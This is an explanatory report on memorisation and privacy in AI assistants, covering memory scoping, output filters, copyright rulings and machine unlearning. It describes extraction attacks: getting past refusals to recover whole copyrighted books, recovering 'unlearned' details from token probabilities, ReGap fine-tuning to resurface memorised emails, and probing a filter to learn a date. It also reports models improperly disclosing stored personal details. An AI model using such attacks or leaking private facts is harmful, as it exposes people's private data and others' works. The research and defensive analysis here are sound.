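The most direct remedy is to give the model only the memories that suit the task. CIMemories offers some evidence that this would work. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of necessary details constant and gradually added inappropriate ones to GPT-5's memory. Improper disclosures rose steadily, while the messages included about the same share of the necessary details. Leaving out the inappropriate details should therefore reduce improper disclosures without making the system worse at the task. But the researchers already knew which details were inappropriate, and a real system has to work that out.

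Separating memories by subject would have kept the divorce number away from the benefits coordinator if the user's work memory didn't contain it. It would not have stopped GPT-5 from telling the financial aid office too much about the user's finances. Some facts also belong under several subjects, as the pregnancy does once the woman applies for maternity leave. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tests a milder version, in which the model still receives the memories, but grouped by subject or arranged in a hierarchy, and must still choose correctly among them.

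*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary based on the audience, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) extends authorisation to the whole life of a memory. Software outside the model establishes who will receive a message before it gives the model any memories. This protects against influence as well as disclosure, because a model that is never told about a user's pregnancy can't write differently because of it. The check works only if someone has labelled each memory with its permitted audience and the system knows who will read the message.

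*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More et al., 2026) favours separate deployments for separate purposes. It examines tools that protect what people type to a model, and all 11 publicly available ones were presented as protection for general chatbot use. A medical assistant with its own memory can follow medical norms more easily than one assistant can follow the norms of every field. However, users would have to repeat facts that more than one assistant needs.

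### Asking the user and training on norms

An assistant can also ask before it uses a sensitive memory. It only needs to ask about the few details in its draft, not all 147. A question like "This message mentions your pregnancy. Keep it?" takes a second to answer and lets the person whom the fact concerns decide. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called PAHF that asks for clarification before it acts and saves the user's corrections for next time.

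Neither CIMemories nor *Loose Lips* let an assistant consult its user, so their results can't show how many disclosures the assistant could prevent by asking first. The benefit would depend on how often the assistant asks, because people who see the same question 20 times a day stop reading it. Saved answers reduce the interruptions but can be applied too widely, for example if an assistant treats permission to tell one doctor about a pregnancy as permission to tell every clinic.

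Developers can instead train models on the norms themselves. Sharma and colleagues point to two methods, CI-RL and PrivAct. CI-RL uses reinforcement learning to make a model reason about whether a disclosure suits its setting, while PrivAct trains agents on preferences for answers that respect privacy. Training can also damage this ability. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be helpful may start revealing stored details unprompted where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers should therefore repeat both disclosure and memorisation tests after every round of fine-tuning.

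### Deleting a fact from everything an agent has stored

Deletion becomes harder as agents do more with the information they store. Suppose the woman's agent plans several trips while she is pregnant. It may store the fact that she is pregnant, a summary that says she avoids long flights, and a reusable set of instructions for booking travel, which researchers call a skill. If she deletes the original memory, the summary and the skill remain. Lin and colleagues point out that each of these must be deleted separately, and that an agent may keep acting on what it derived from a deleted record even after it stops reading the record itself.

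To fully delete a fact, such as a user's pregnancy, the system has to record which summaries and skills it built from which memories, so that it can rebuild them without that fact. Without such records, a developer must either search for traces of the fact or delete far more than the user asked for, including useful, unrelated preferences. If the company has also trained a model on the chat, these deletions do not change the model's weights.

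A tester could check deletion by telling an agent about an invented pregnancy, letting it plan some trips, and then deleting the fact from every place the company's instructions list. The tester would then ask for new trips and compare the suggestions with those from an account that never contained the pregnancy. Asking the agent whether it remembers a pregnancy would be a weaker test, because a leftover instruction to avoid long flights doesn't mention one.

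## Can output checks stop memorised material from being reproduced?

When a model has memorised a telephone number, the developer can still check the model's output and try to block the number before anyone sees it. Such output filters are good at catching long word-for-word copies of text the developer has on file. They are much worse at catching copies with small changes, and a developer can't safely keep a complete file of private chats to check against.

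### How output checks work

The simplest check searches the model's answer for text the developer wants to protect. Software splits each protected document into overlapping runs of, say, six words and stores them in a searchable index. It then splits the answer in the same way and looks up each run. If any run matches, the software withholds the answer or shows it with a reference to the original.

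A developer can also run this check while the model is writing. Before adding a token, the software checks whether it would complete a run in the index when joined to the tokens just before it. If it would, the software picks a different token. The user still gets an answer, and no run from the index appears in it.

Developers can also train a model to refuse, which requires no index. During post-training, they include examples in which someone asks for the full text of a novel and the assistant declines or offers a summary. This makes the model less likely to recite the novel but leaves the text in its weights, and further training can undo the refusal. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of New York Times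 articles.

Detectors for personal details look for kinds of information instead of particular texts. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, described earlier as a tool for cleaning training data, could also label the names and numbers in an answer so that software can mask them. A detector can catch a telephone number that isn't in any index, but it can't tell a stranger's number from the number of a restaurant the user asked about.

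Using the same detector on both the training data and the answers adds less protection than using two detectors that make unrelated mistakes, because the same detector will tend to miss the same unusual names both times. A second detector that was as good as Privacy Filter but made unrelated mistakes would miss only about one in 50 of the details that Privacy Filter had missed.

### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

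An early study by GitHub (2021) examined how often Copilot, its coding assistant, recited existing code. The study set aside overlaps shorter than about 60 words, which removed more than 99 per cent of the suggestions and left 473 for a person to examine. In June 2022 the company introduced a filter that lets programmers block suggestions matching public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

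GitHub still uses a threshold of about 150 characters. It compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on its site. Depending on the settings, Copilot either discards a match or shows it with links to the original files and the name of any licence. Some Copilot products cannot block matches and can only show references. Matches typically occur in less than 1 per cent of suggestions.

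The index leaves out private repositories and all code outside GitHub. The company refreshes it every few months, so it can also miss recently published code. Leaving out private repositories makes sense, because a link to a matching private file would reveal something about that file. But if a model had memorised private code, this filter would not stop it from reproducing that code for a stranger.

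A limit of 150 characters suits programming, where thousands of projects share short standard passages, but it is far too long to catch personal details. The sentence "My sister Hana's cancer scan has moved to 3 May." is less than a third of that length, and a telephone number has about a dozen characters. Copilot therefore needs a different check for these, and GitHub lists one for "unique identifiers" among the tests a suggestion must pass.

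### How one changed word defeats an exact match

Suppose an index contains the sentence about Hana, and the filter blocks any run of six words that appears in the index. The model writes, "My sister Hana's cancer scan was moved to 3 May." This matches the original for five words before "was" and four words after it, so the filter lets it through. The reader still learns Hana's name, her illness and the date of her scan.

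A filter that blocks tokens during writing can itself cause a near-copy. If each word is one token, "has" would complete a six-word match after "My sister Hana's cancer scan", so the filter blocks it and the model writes "was". This breaks the match, and the model can then continue with the memorised words "moved to 3 May".

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped every word-for-word copy of the training data. Models still leaked memorised text when a prompt asked for it in a slightly different style, and sometimes even with the original prompt.

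Blocking shorter runs would catch more altered copies, but also more writing that wasn't copied. A five-word limit would stop the sentence about Hana, but also any answer containing "two cups on the table" if that phrase occurred in a protected novel. Cooper uses this phrase to criticise another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which counted five-word matches towards its claim that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 90 per cent of a book. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call a match extraction. A filter can reasonably use a lower limit, because wrongly blocking a sentence does less harm than wrongly accusing a company of copying, but a five-word limit would constantly interrupt ordinary answers.

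Some filters tolerate small changes. Copilot's filter ignores spaces and line breaks, so a copy with different indentation still matches, but renaming a variable could prevent a match. A more tolerant filter cuts the output and the original into short pieces and counts how many they share. The ten-word sentence about Hana contains eight overlapping three-word pieces, and changing "has" to "was" alters three of them. The other five still match, so a filter that blocks any text sharing at least half its pieces with the original would catch the altered sentence.

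A paraphrase or a translation would still get through, unless the filter compared meanings and accepted the false matches described earlier.

### Estimating the risk of near copies

Developers can measure how often a model would produce an altered copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give the model the opening of a training text and define the risk as the total probability of every continuation close enough to the original:

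risk = sum of P(v | opening) over all continuations v with distance(v, original) ≤ ε.

Here P(v | opening) is the probability that the model continues the opening with v. The distance is the number of token changes, additions or removals needed to turn v into the original, and ε is the largest distance the tester allows.

In one example, Llama 1 13B had a 0.1431 probability of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Two slightly different versions had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the total risk was at least 0.3579. A test for exact copies would detect the passage about one time in seven, although the model produces an exact or nearly exact copy more than one time in three.

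An exact-match filter would achieve little here. If it discarded only the exact copy, the two altered versions would still appear about 21 per cent of the time. If the model then generated new answers until one passed, that figure would rise to about 25 per cent (0.2148 / (1 − 0.1431)).

A passage has too many near copies for testers to add up the probability of each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two substitutions. Testers could instead sample many answers and count the near copies, but reliably estimating a one-in-1,000 risk would take about 100,000 answers for each passage.

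Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search, which follows only the most probable continuations. At each step, the software extends each of 20 partial continuations with the model's 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the last token, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original text. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 answers.

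With this method, 2.57 per cent of the Wikipedia passages tested on OLMo 2 32B had a risk of at least one in 1,000, compared with 1.42 per cent when the researchers counted only exact copies. In some cases, the exact risk was zero but the near-copy risk was above 0.85. The method gives a minimum because the search may drop some near copies, so a low result doesn't prove a passage is safe. It also requires the model's probabilities, which the developer of a closed assistant has but outsiders usually don't.

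### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a formal standard that requires no judgement about how similar two texts are. It compares the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. In its strictest form, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

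p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x),

where safe_C is a model trained without C. With k = 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe one to write any particular text. If the safe model would write a certain page of a novel with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the real one would write it with a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁷. It could therefore almost never recite the page in one answer.

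The main objection is that the limit applies to each answer separately. Suppose the safe model gives the correct next word of the novel a probability of one in 1,000. With k = 10, the real model may supply that word with certainty. A user who asks for one word at a time could then collect the whole novel, even though every answer satisfies the definition. Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can allow word-for-word copying.

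Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2023) objected in *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* that copyright law lets people reuse the facts and ideas in a book, so a model trained on the book may lawfully differ a great deal from one trained without it.

The standard gives short private details weak protection, even in a single answer. A model that had never seen a random four-digit code would guess it one time in 10,000. With k = 10, a model that meets the standard could reveal it about 10 per cent of the time.

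### Extracting books from commercial models

Commercial assistants combine trained refusals with other safeguards, and outsiders can't see exactly which ones. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well four of these assistants protected eleven books still in copyright. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and counted only long, continuous passages that matched a book almost word for word. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

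| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of one other copyrighted book and two whose copyright had expired, but most of the experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. The researchers had mainly chosen books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, so the share for an average book is probably lower.

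Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank the companies' safeguards in general. But some differences are large enough to be informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of a famous novel when asked to, so their refusal training evidently didn't cover this request. A match filter with the novel in its index should have stopped them, which suggests that no such filter was protecting the book. The researchers used the companies' services for programmers, and the consumer apps may have had further checks.

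The book was hardest to extract from GPT-4.1. The researchers needed 5,179 attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 258 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. But a model that usually refuses may still comply if someone keeps trying. If it refuses 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Developers therefore also need to detect accounts that send thousands of similar requests.

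Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. After the 90 days, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models date from 2025, so the figures don't show how well current assistants resist it.

### Is memorised text inside a model a copy?

If the law treats memorised text inside a model as a copy, a perfect output filter would not make the model lawful. The Munich Regional Court I took this view on 11 November 2025, in a case the German music collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

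The court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany and to stop reproducing them. European law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court held that this exception covers training only if the model does not memorise the works.

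The judges acknowledged that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model but still required them to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies may need output filters, licences and retraining. A filter could stop lyrics from reaching users but would not remove the copy that the court found in the model's weights. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026).

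The same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, on 31 July 2026 in a case about six songs. The court again held that memorisation was reproduction and that the data mining exception did not cover it, as Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain a picture or a song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges held Suno, not its users, mainly responsible for the infringing music because fairly simple prompts repeatedly produced it, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. This judgment is not yet final either.

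A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain infringing copies of Getty's pictures, according to the law firm CMS. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty has permission to appeal on what "infringing copy" means.

The European Union's highest court may not settle the disagreement soon. In the court's first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher has sued Google over news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on those articles. Szpunar discusses the questions anyway but warns that some of the views in the opinion are provisional.

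As of 2026, American courts had not decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where someone can extract the work easily, although they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. If courts take this approach, a company's safeguards might affect whether its model counts as a copy. Safeguards should matter less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can train its refusals away.

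*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. It compares a model to a PDF of a book, encrypted with a key nobody has. The file contains all the information in the book but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can read it. The paper adds that researchers often extract a text by deliberately supplying part of it. It argues that courts and developers should judge a model by its outputs.

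Their objection is persuasive when a tester has to supply most of a passage to get the rest. It is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which reproduced most of a novel when prompted with a tiny part of it, and for Suno, whose users needed only simple prompts.

Judging outputs would also affect which filter a company needs. Haviv and colleagues explain that American law protects a factual news article only against near-identical copying, but a reworded novel may infringe if it keeps the original's characters and plot structure. A match filter could therefore protect a news article reasonably well while letting through an unlawful imitation of a novel.

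### From published books to private chats

Copyright doesn't protect facts, but in a private chat the facts are usually what need protection. A filter that stops the model from copying the woman's sentence doesn't protect Hana if the model can still give Hana's diagnosis and scan date in other words.

Memorisation is a smaller risk for most chats than for famous books. A bestselling novel probably appears in training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, whereas most private messages appear once. The extraction of a whole Harry Potter book is therefore weak evidence of how much of a single chat could be extracted. It is more relevant to an address that someone types into dozens of conversations.

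Match filters are much harder to use for chats than for published work. GitHub can index public code because anyone may already read it. An index of chats would be a second copy of people's private conversations, and the company would have to keep it for as long as it used any model trained on them. If a user deleted a chat and the company removed it from the index, the filter could no longer stop the model from reproducing what it had memorised from that chat.

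The company could instead store fingerprints, which are codes calculated from pieces of text in a way that is hard to reverse. This hides long passages fairly well but not short details. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so someone who stole the index could calculate the fingerprint of each one and see which matched.

The filter could also leak information through what it blocks. Suppose a stranger asks the assistant to repeat "Hana's cancer scan has moved to 1 May", then tries 2 May and 3 May. If the filter blocks only the 3 May version, the stranger has learned the date.

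A developer can do without the index by checking where each detail in an answer came from. A detector finds each name, address or number, and the software looks for it in the current conversation and in any web page the assistant has just opened. The software masks any detail it finds in neither. The woman could still ask for the date of Hana's scan a few messages after typing it, but a stranger who got the model to output Hana's address would see only a blank. The imaginary writing assistant needs a check of this kind to follow its rule, which lets it repeat a detail only to the person who typed it and only in the same conversation.

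This check would sometimes mask useful information, such as a public helpline number that the model knew from training, unless the assistant looked the number up first. It would not stop an assistant from telling a manager about a pregnancy recorded in its persistent memory, because the software places stored memories in the conversation. It would also let through anything the detector missed, including stories like that of the nurse with twins, which contain no name or number to mask.

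Before release, the developer can at least measure the risk for a sample of the chats it trained on. It has the original text and the model's probabilities, so it can apply the method of Cooper and colleagues to openings from those chats.

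## Can a user's contribution be taken out of a trained model?

An output filter can hide the date of Hana's scan, but whatever the model learned about it stays in the weights. If the woman who typed the message asks for it to be deleted, the company could delete its stored copy of the chat, exclude the chat from the next training run, or suppress the details in the current model's answers. It could also change the model to behave as if it had never trained on the chat, which researchers call unlearning. A company can do any one of these without the others.

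### What a deletion request achieves

Suppose the woman typed her message to Claude on 10 March 2026 with training switched on, and deleted the chat on 10 June. Under the policy described earlier, deleting the chat removes it from her history and keeps it out of later training runs, but doesn't change a model that Anthropic started training on it in May. Until Anthropic retires that model, Hana's only protection is whatever general checks the company applies to the model's answers.

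Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever, promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts. In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, alleged that Everalbum had kept them indefinitely. According to the FTC, the settlement required the company to delete those files and the models it had developed using its users' photos and videos.

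### Retraining from scratch or in shards

The surest way to remove a chat's effect is to delete the chat and retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data, because a model can't learn from a chat it never processed. Retraining a large language model for each request is far too expensive. If the company used the chat only in fine-tuning, it can return to the version it saved before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning without the chat, which costs much less.

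In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of retraining that requires less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. The models exchange no information during training, so a chat can affect only the model whose shard contains it. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by a vote.

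Suppose a developer trains a separate model on each of ten equal shards of data, and training time is proportional to the amount of data. If all of one user's chats are in one shard, the developer retrains only that shard's model, which takes 90 per cent less time than retraining all ten. If the chats are spread across all ten shards, the developer must retrain every model and saves no time.

Slicing reduces retraining time further. The developer trains each shard's model in stages, adding one slice of data at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before each slice. If there are ten stages of equal length and the user's chats are all in the eighth slice, the developer loads the copy saved before that stage and repeats only the last three. This takes 3 per cent of the time for full retraining. If the chats are in the first slice, slicing saves no time. For a randomly chosen slice, the average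 is 5.5 per cent of the time for full retraining.

Random placement soon eliminates the saving. If a user's k chats are assigned to ten shards at random, they affect 10 × (1 − 0.9^k) shards on average.

| Chats from one user | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost compared with full retraining, without slicing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 88% |
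| 50 | 9.9 | 99% |

A developer should therefore keep each person's chats in one shard. But Hana's relatives may each have typed the same news from accounts in different shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that requests from different people also add up. If 50 users in randomly chosen shards ask for deletion in the same week, the developer has to retrain nearly everything, even though each user's chats are in one shard. With 1,000 shards, the same 50 requests would affect about 49 shards and take about 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data.

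Smaller shards make weaker models. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks, but complex ones require methods such as transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data. An assistant built this way would also have to run ten models for every reply. A more practical version might train one large model on public text, then fine-tune a small add-on for each shard of chats, so that a deletion request affects only an add-on.

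Any kind of retraining requires the developer to find the chats a person wants removed. A developer that has unlinked conversations from accounts, as Anthropic does with rated chats, may be unable to do so. The developer also needs to know which later models were trained on the original model's outputs, since synthetic chats can carry some of what that model had learned.

### How approximate unlearning works

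Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it a little further to undo part of what it learned. The audit by Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gives the general goal that many methods share. The training program adjusts the weights to increase

average loss on the forget set + λ × average preservation score on the retain set.

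The forget set contains the data to be removed, and the retain set is a sample of the data the model should keep. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a single token, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. If unlearning lowers the probability of the correct date of Hana's scan from 0.9 to 0.001, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 6.9. The preservation score is higher when the model still does well on the retain set, and λ is the weight given to that score.

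Gradient ascent, the simplest method, addresses only the first part of this goal. Because the loss it maximises has no upper limit, it can damage the model's other abilities. Gradient difference adds a reward for predicting the retain set well, and another version penalises moving away from the original model's predictions on that set. Preference optimisation instead trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten data with a refusal such as "I don't know". Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the private answer as the rejected one in a preference comparison, which lowers its probability more gradually than gradient ascent does.

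Developers usually test the result by asking for the forgotten details and checking that the answers are wrong, then asking about other subjects and checking that the answers are still right. A stricter test compares the model with one retrained without the forget set. This comparison can reveal a model that gets the forgotten details wrong too often. For example, a model with no information about a person's blood type, guessing at random among the eight common types, would be right one time in eight. A model that never names the correct type has probably learned to avoid it.

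### Recovering details a model had supposedly forgotten

Hu and colleagues used this avoidance to recover private details. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and wrote four questions about each detail. They fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until both reproduced every answer exactly. Then they tried to remove some of the details with five unlearning methods.

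After unlearning with gradient ascent and the penalty, DeepSeek gave nonsense answers to questions about the chosen postcodes and got a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers then gave the model the start of the answer and, at each position, picked the letter or digit it assigned the lowest probability, depending on which belonged there. This recovered about 97 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information.

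Suppose the first digit of a number is 7. A model that had never seen the number might give each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. If gradient ascent pushes the probability of 7 down to 0.00001, the other nine rise to about 0.11. Anyone who can read the probabilities can then pick out the 7, because its probability is far lower than the rest. Fairoze and colleagues told models to protect a secret number, and the models revealed it in a similar way, by avoiding it.

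Preference optimisation failed differently. It trained the model to give "don't know" answers, but when the researchers restricted its output to characters that fitted the format, the most probable ones were often correct.

| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error when limited to the right format | Meaning of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% | Right nine times in ten |
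| Year of birth | 82% | 3% | About 0.6 years out on average |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% | Less than one wrong character in six |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% | About three corrections needed in nine digits |

NPO held up better against the same simple searches, which recovered little more than ordinary questions did. However, the model had also forgotten less to begin with, and its error for years of birth was only 55 per cent. It also retained some trace of the postcodes. When the researchers used the model's probabilities to draw up longer lists of likely postcodes, the best candidate was closer to the truth than the best of the same number of random guesses.

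These results are convincing because the researchers also trained a model without the chosen details, and picking its least probable characters did not make its answers more accurate, apart from small chance variations. But the 97 per cent comes from a small test of five people's postcodes. The score counts characters, so about 29 out of 30 were correct. The models had also memorised the records perfectly, which is unlikely for a single message in a large assistant's training data, and the auditors needed access to the probabilities. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues used simple methods and expect better ones to recover more. They also found that settings which resisted recovery often made the model less useful.

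*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) takes a more general approach, estimating how much information about the forgotten data the original and unlearned models still share, which it calls residual knowledge. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attack. A developer could use this measure to make a model decline questions where much of that information remains.

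### "Sleeping Secrets"

A model may also stop revealing a detail because it has since trained on other data. In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether further fine-tuning could bring such details back. They trained small open models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text until the models reproduced fewer of the addresses. They set aside 100 addresses as targets.

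Their attack, ReGap, uses no real addresses. The attacker asks the model for the addresses of various people, keeps the 50 answers the model gives the highest probability, right or wrong, and fine-tunes the model on them. In all six models, one round increased the number of target addresses recovered, by 6 to 21 out of 100. GPT-2 Medium went from 42 to 63 and GPT-2 Large from 55 to 72.

The researchers then applied the same changes to a version of GPT-2 Medium that had never trained on the target addresses. This model produced 13 of them both before and after, presumably because some addresses are easy to guess from a name. The attack therefore depends on what the model had learned earlier. The attack also worked when the fine-tuning used only people who were not among the memorised names, and the two GPT-2 models produced about 15 and 14 more addresses.

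Li and colleagues warn that routine customisation could have the same effect. Their main experiment was a deliberate attack, and the gain disappeared when the questions used to generate the training answers did not name anyone. But fine-tuning on 50 real pairs of names and addresses recovered more than ReGap. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own staff directory might expose other people's addresses by accident. The danger is smaller for random codes, because recovery fell sharply when the link between a name and the answer followed no pattern.

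ReGap recovered almost no additional addresses after explicit unlearning with NPO. The number recovered rose from 71 to 71.3 on average with moderate unlearning and stayed at 32 with stronger unlearning. This is only partly reassuring, since 32 is well above the 13 that a model could guess. Other research cited by Li and colleagues has found that later fine-tuning can reverse apparent unlearning.

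According to the study, low recovery should not be treated as proof of deletion. Before the attack, GPT-2 Medium produced only 42 of the 100 addresses. A tester could have concluded that the other 58 were gone, yet the attack raised the total by 21. A successful attack also does not show that each address was stored intact, because the model may have assembled some from partial traces and common patterns.

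### The right to erasure and Opinion 28/2024

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. They can have a company delete their personal data if, for example, it no longer needs the data, they have withdrawn the consent it relied on, or it processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, such as for data needed for legal claims. It belongs to the person the data is about, so Hana could use it even though she never had an account, but she may not know that the company holds anything about her. The article doesn't mention trained models, so its effect on them depends on whether a model contains personal data.

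The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so a model is not always anonymous just because it consists only of numbers, and that regulators must judge each model separately.

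A model counts as anonymous only if the probability that someone will extract personal data directly from it and the probability that someone will obtain such data, deliberately or not, through questions are both insignificant. This must hold for every person whose data went into training. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, so they may expect more testing of a model that anyone can use than of one open only to a company's employees.

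A model with a low average rate of memorisation still fails this standard if one person's address can easily be extracted. As the opinion notes, tests provide evidence only against the attacks they cover. The company also has to document how its model meets the standard. If a model meets it and using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, so there would be no personal data in the weights to erase.

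The opinion also distinguishes measures that affect only outputs, such as filters. These may make it harder to obtain personal data by asking questions, but they don't stop someone with access to the model from extracting it directly. A company that relied on a filter alone would therefore have shown only half of what the test requires.

### Changes under negotiation in Europe

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that gets into training sets unintentionally. Developers would have to avoid collecting it and erase what they find. If erasure would take disproportionate effort, they could instead protect the data and keep it out of the model's outputs.

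The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. Under this version, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company may rely on blocking outputs only if deletion is technically impossible. That sounds stricter than the Commission's wording, because high cost alone would not be an excuse. However, retraining is nearly always possible in principle, so courts would have to decide whether a ruinous cost makes deletion "impossible".

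The Council would also state in the GDPR that companies may develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, but it would guarantee people the right to object whatever the legal basis. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, on which the EDPB's test rests. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that the change creates "massive loopholes" for AI companies. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

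The court rulings on memorisation described earlier concerned copyright, and neither court decided what a company owes a person who asks for erasure. The Munich court's view was that a model contains copies of what it memorised, which suggests that a filter would leave the memorised material in the model. The English High Court did not share that view.

### American orders to delete models

The FTC can order a company to destroy a model as part of a case about how the company obtained the data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly collected data from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. In a later case, the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy its models.

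Deleting a model removes everyone's contribution at once, so nobody has to test whether one person's data is still in it. But it punishes a company for unlawful conduct and does not give individuals a way to have their own data removed. It also fails if copies survive elsewhere or other models have learned from the deleted one.

The FTC has recently been less enthusiastic about such orders. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) reported that the settlement included no financial penalty and did not directly address the shared data. According to Law360, commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that deletion remedies, though still available, "are viewed as the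 more extreme measures".

Clarifai deleted the photos and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, although the agency did not accuse it of wrongdoing. The company told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports. It had held the photos for almost 12 years. It did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them are still in use.

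### Is suppression an adequate answer to an erasure request?

Defenders of suppression argue that Hana is harmed if a stranger learns about her scan, and that nobody learns about it merely because a company stores the model's weights on a server. If the company keeps the weights secure and its filter works, she gets most of what she wants within days. Retraining a large model for her would cost a great deal and take months, for a message the model probably never memorised. Approximate unlearning is quicker, but the audits show that it may leave her details recoverable or damage the model for everyone else. European law already requires something similar of search engines, which must sometimes remove a page from the results for a person's name while the page itself stays online.

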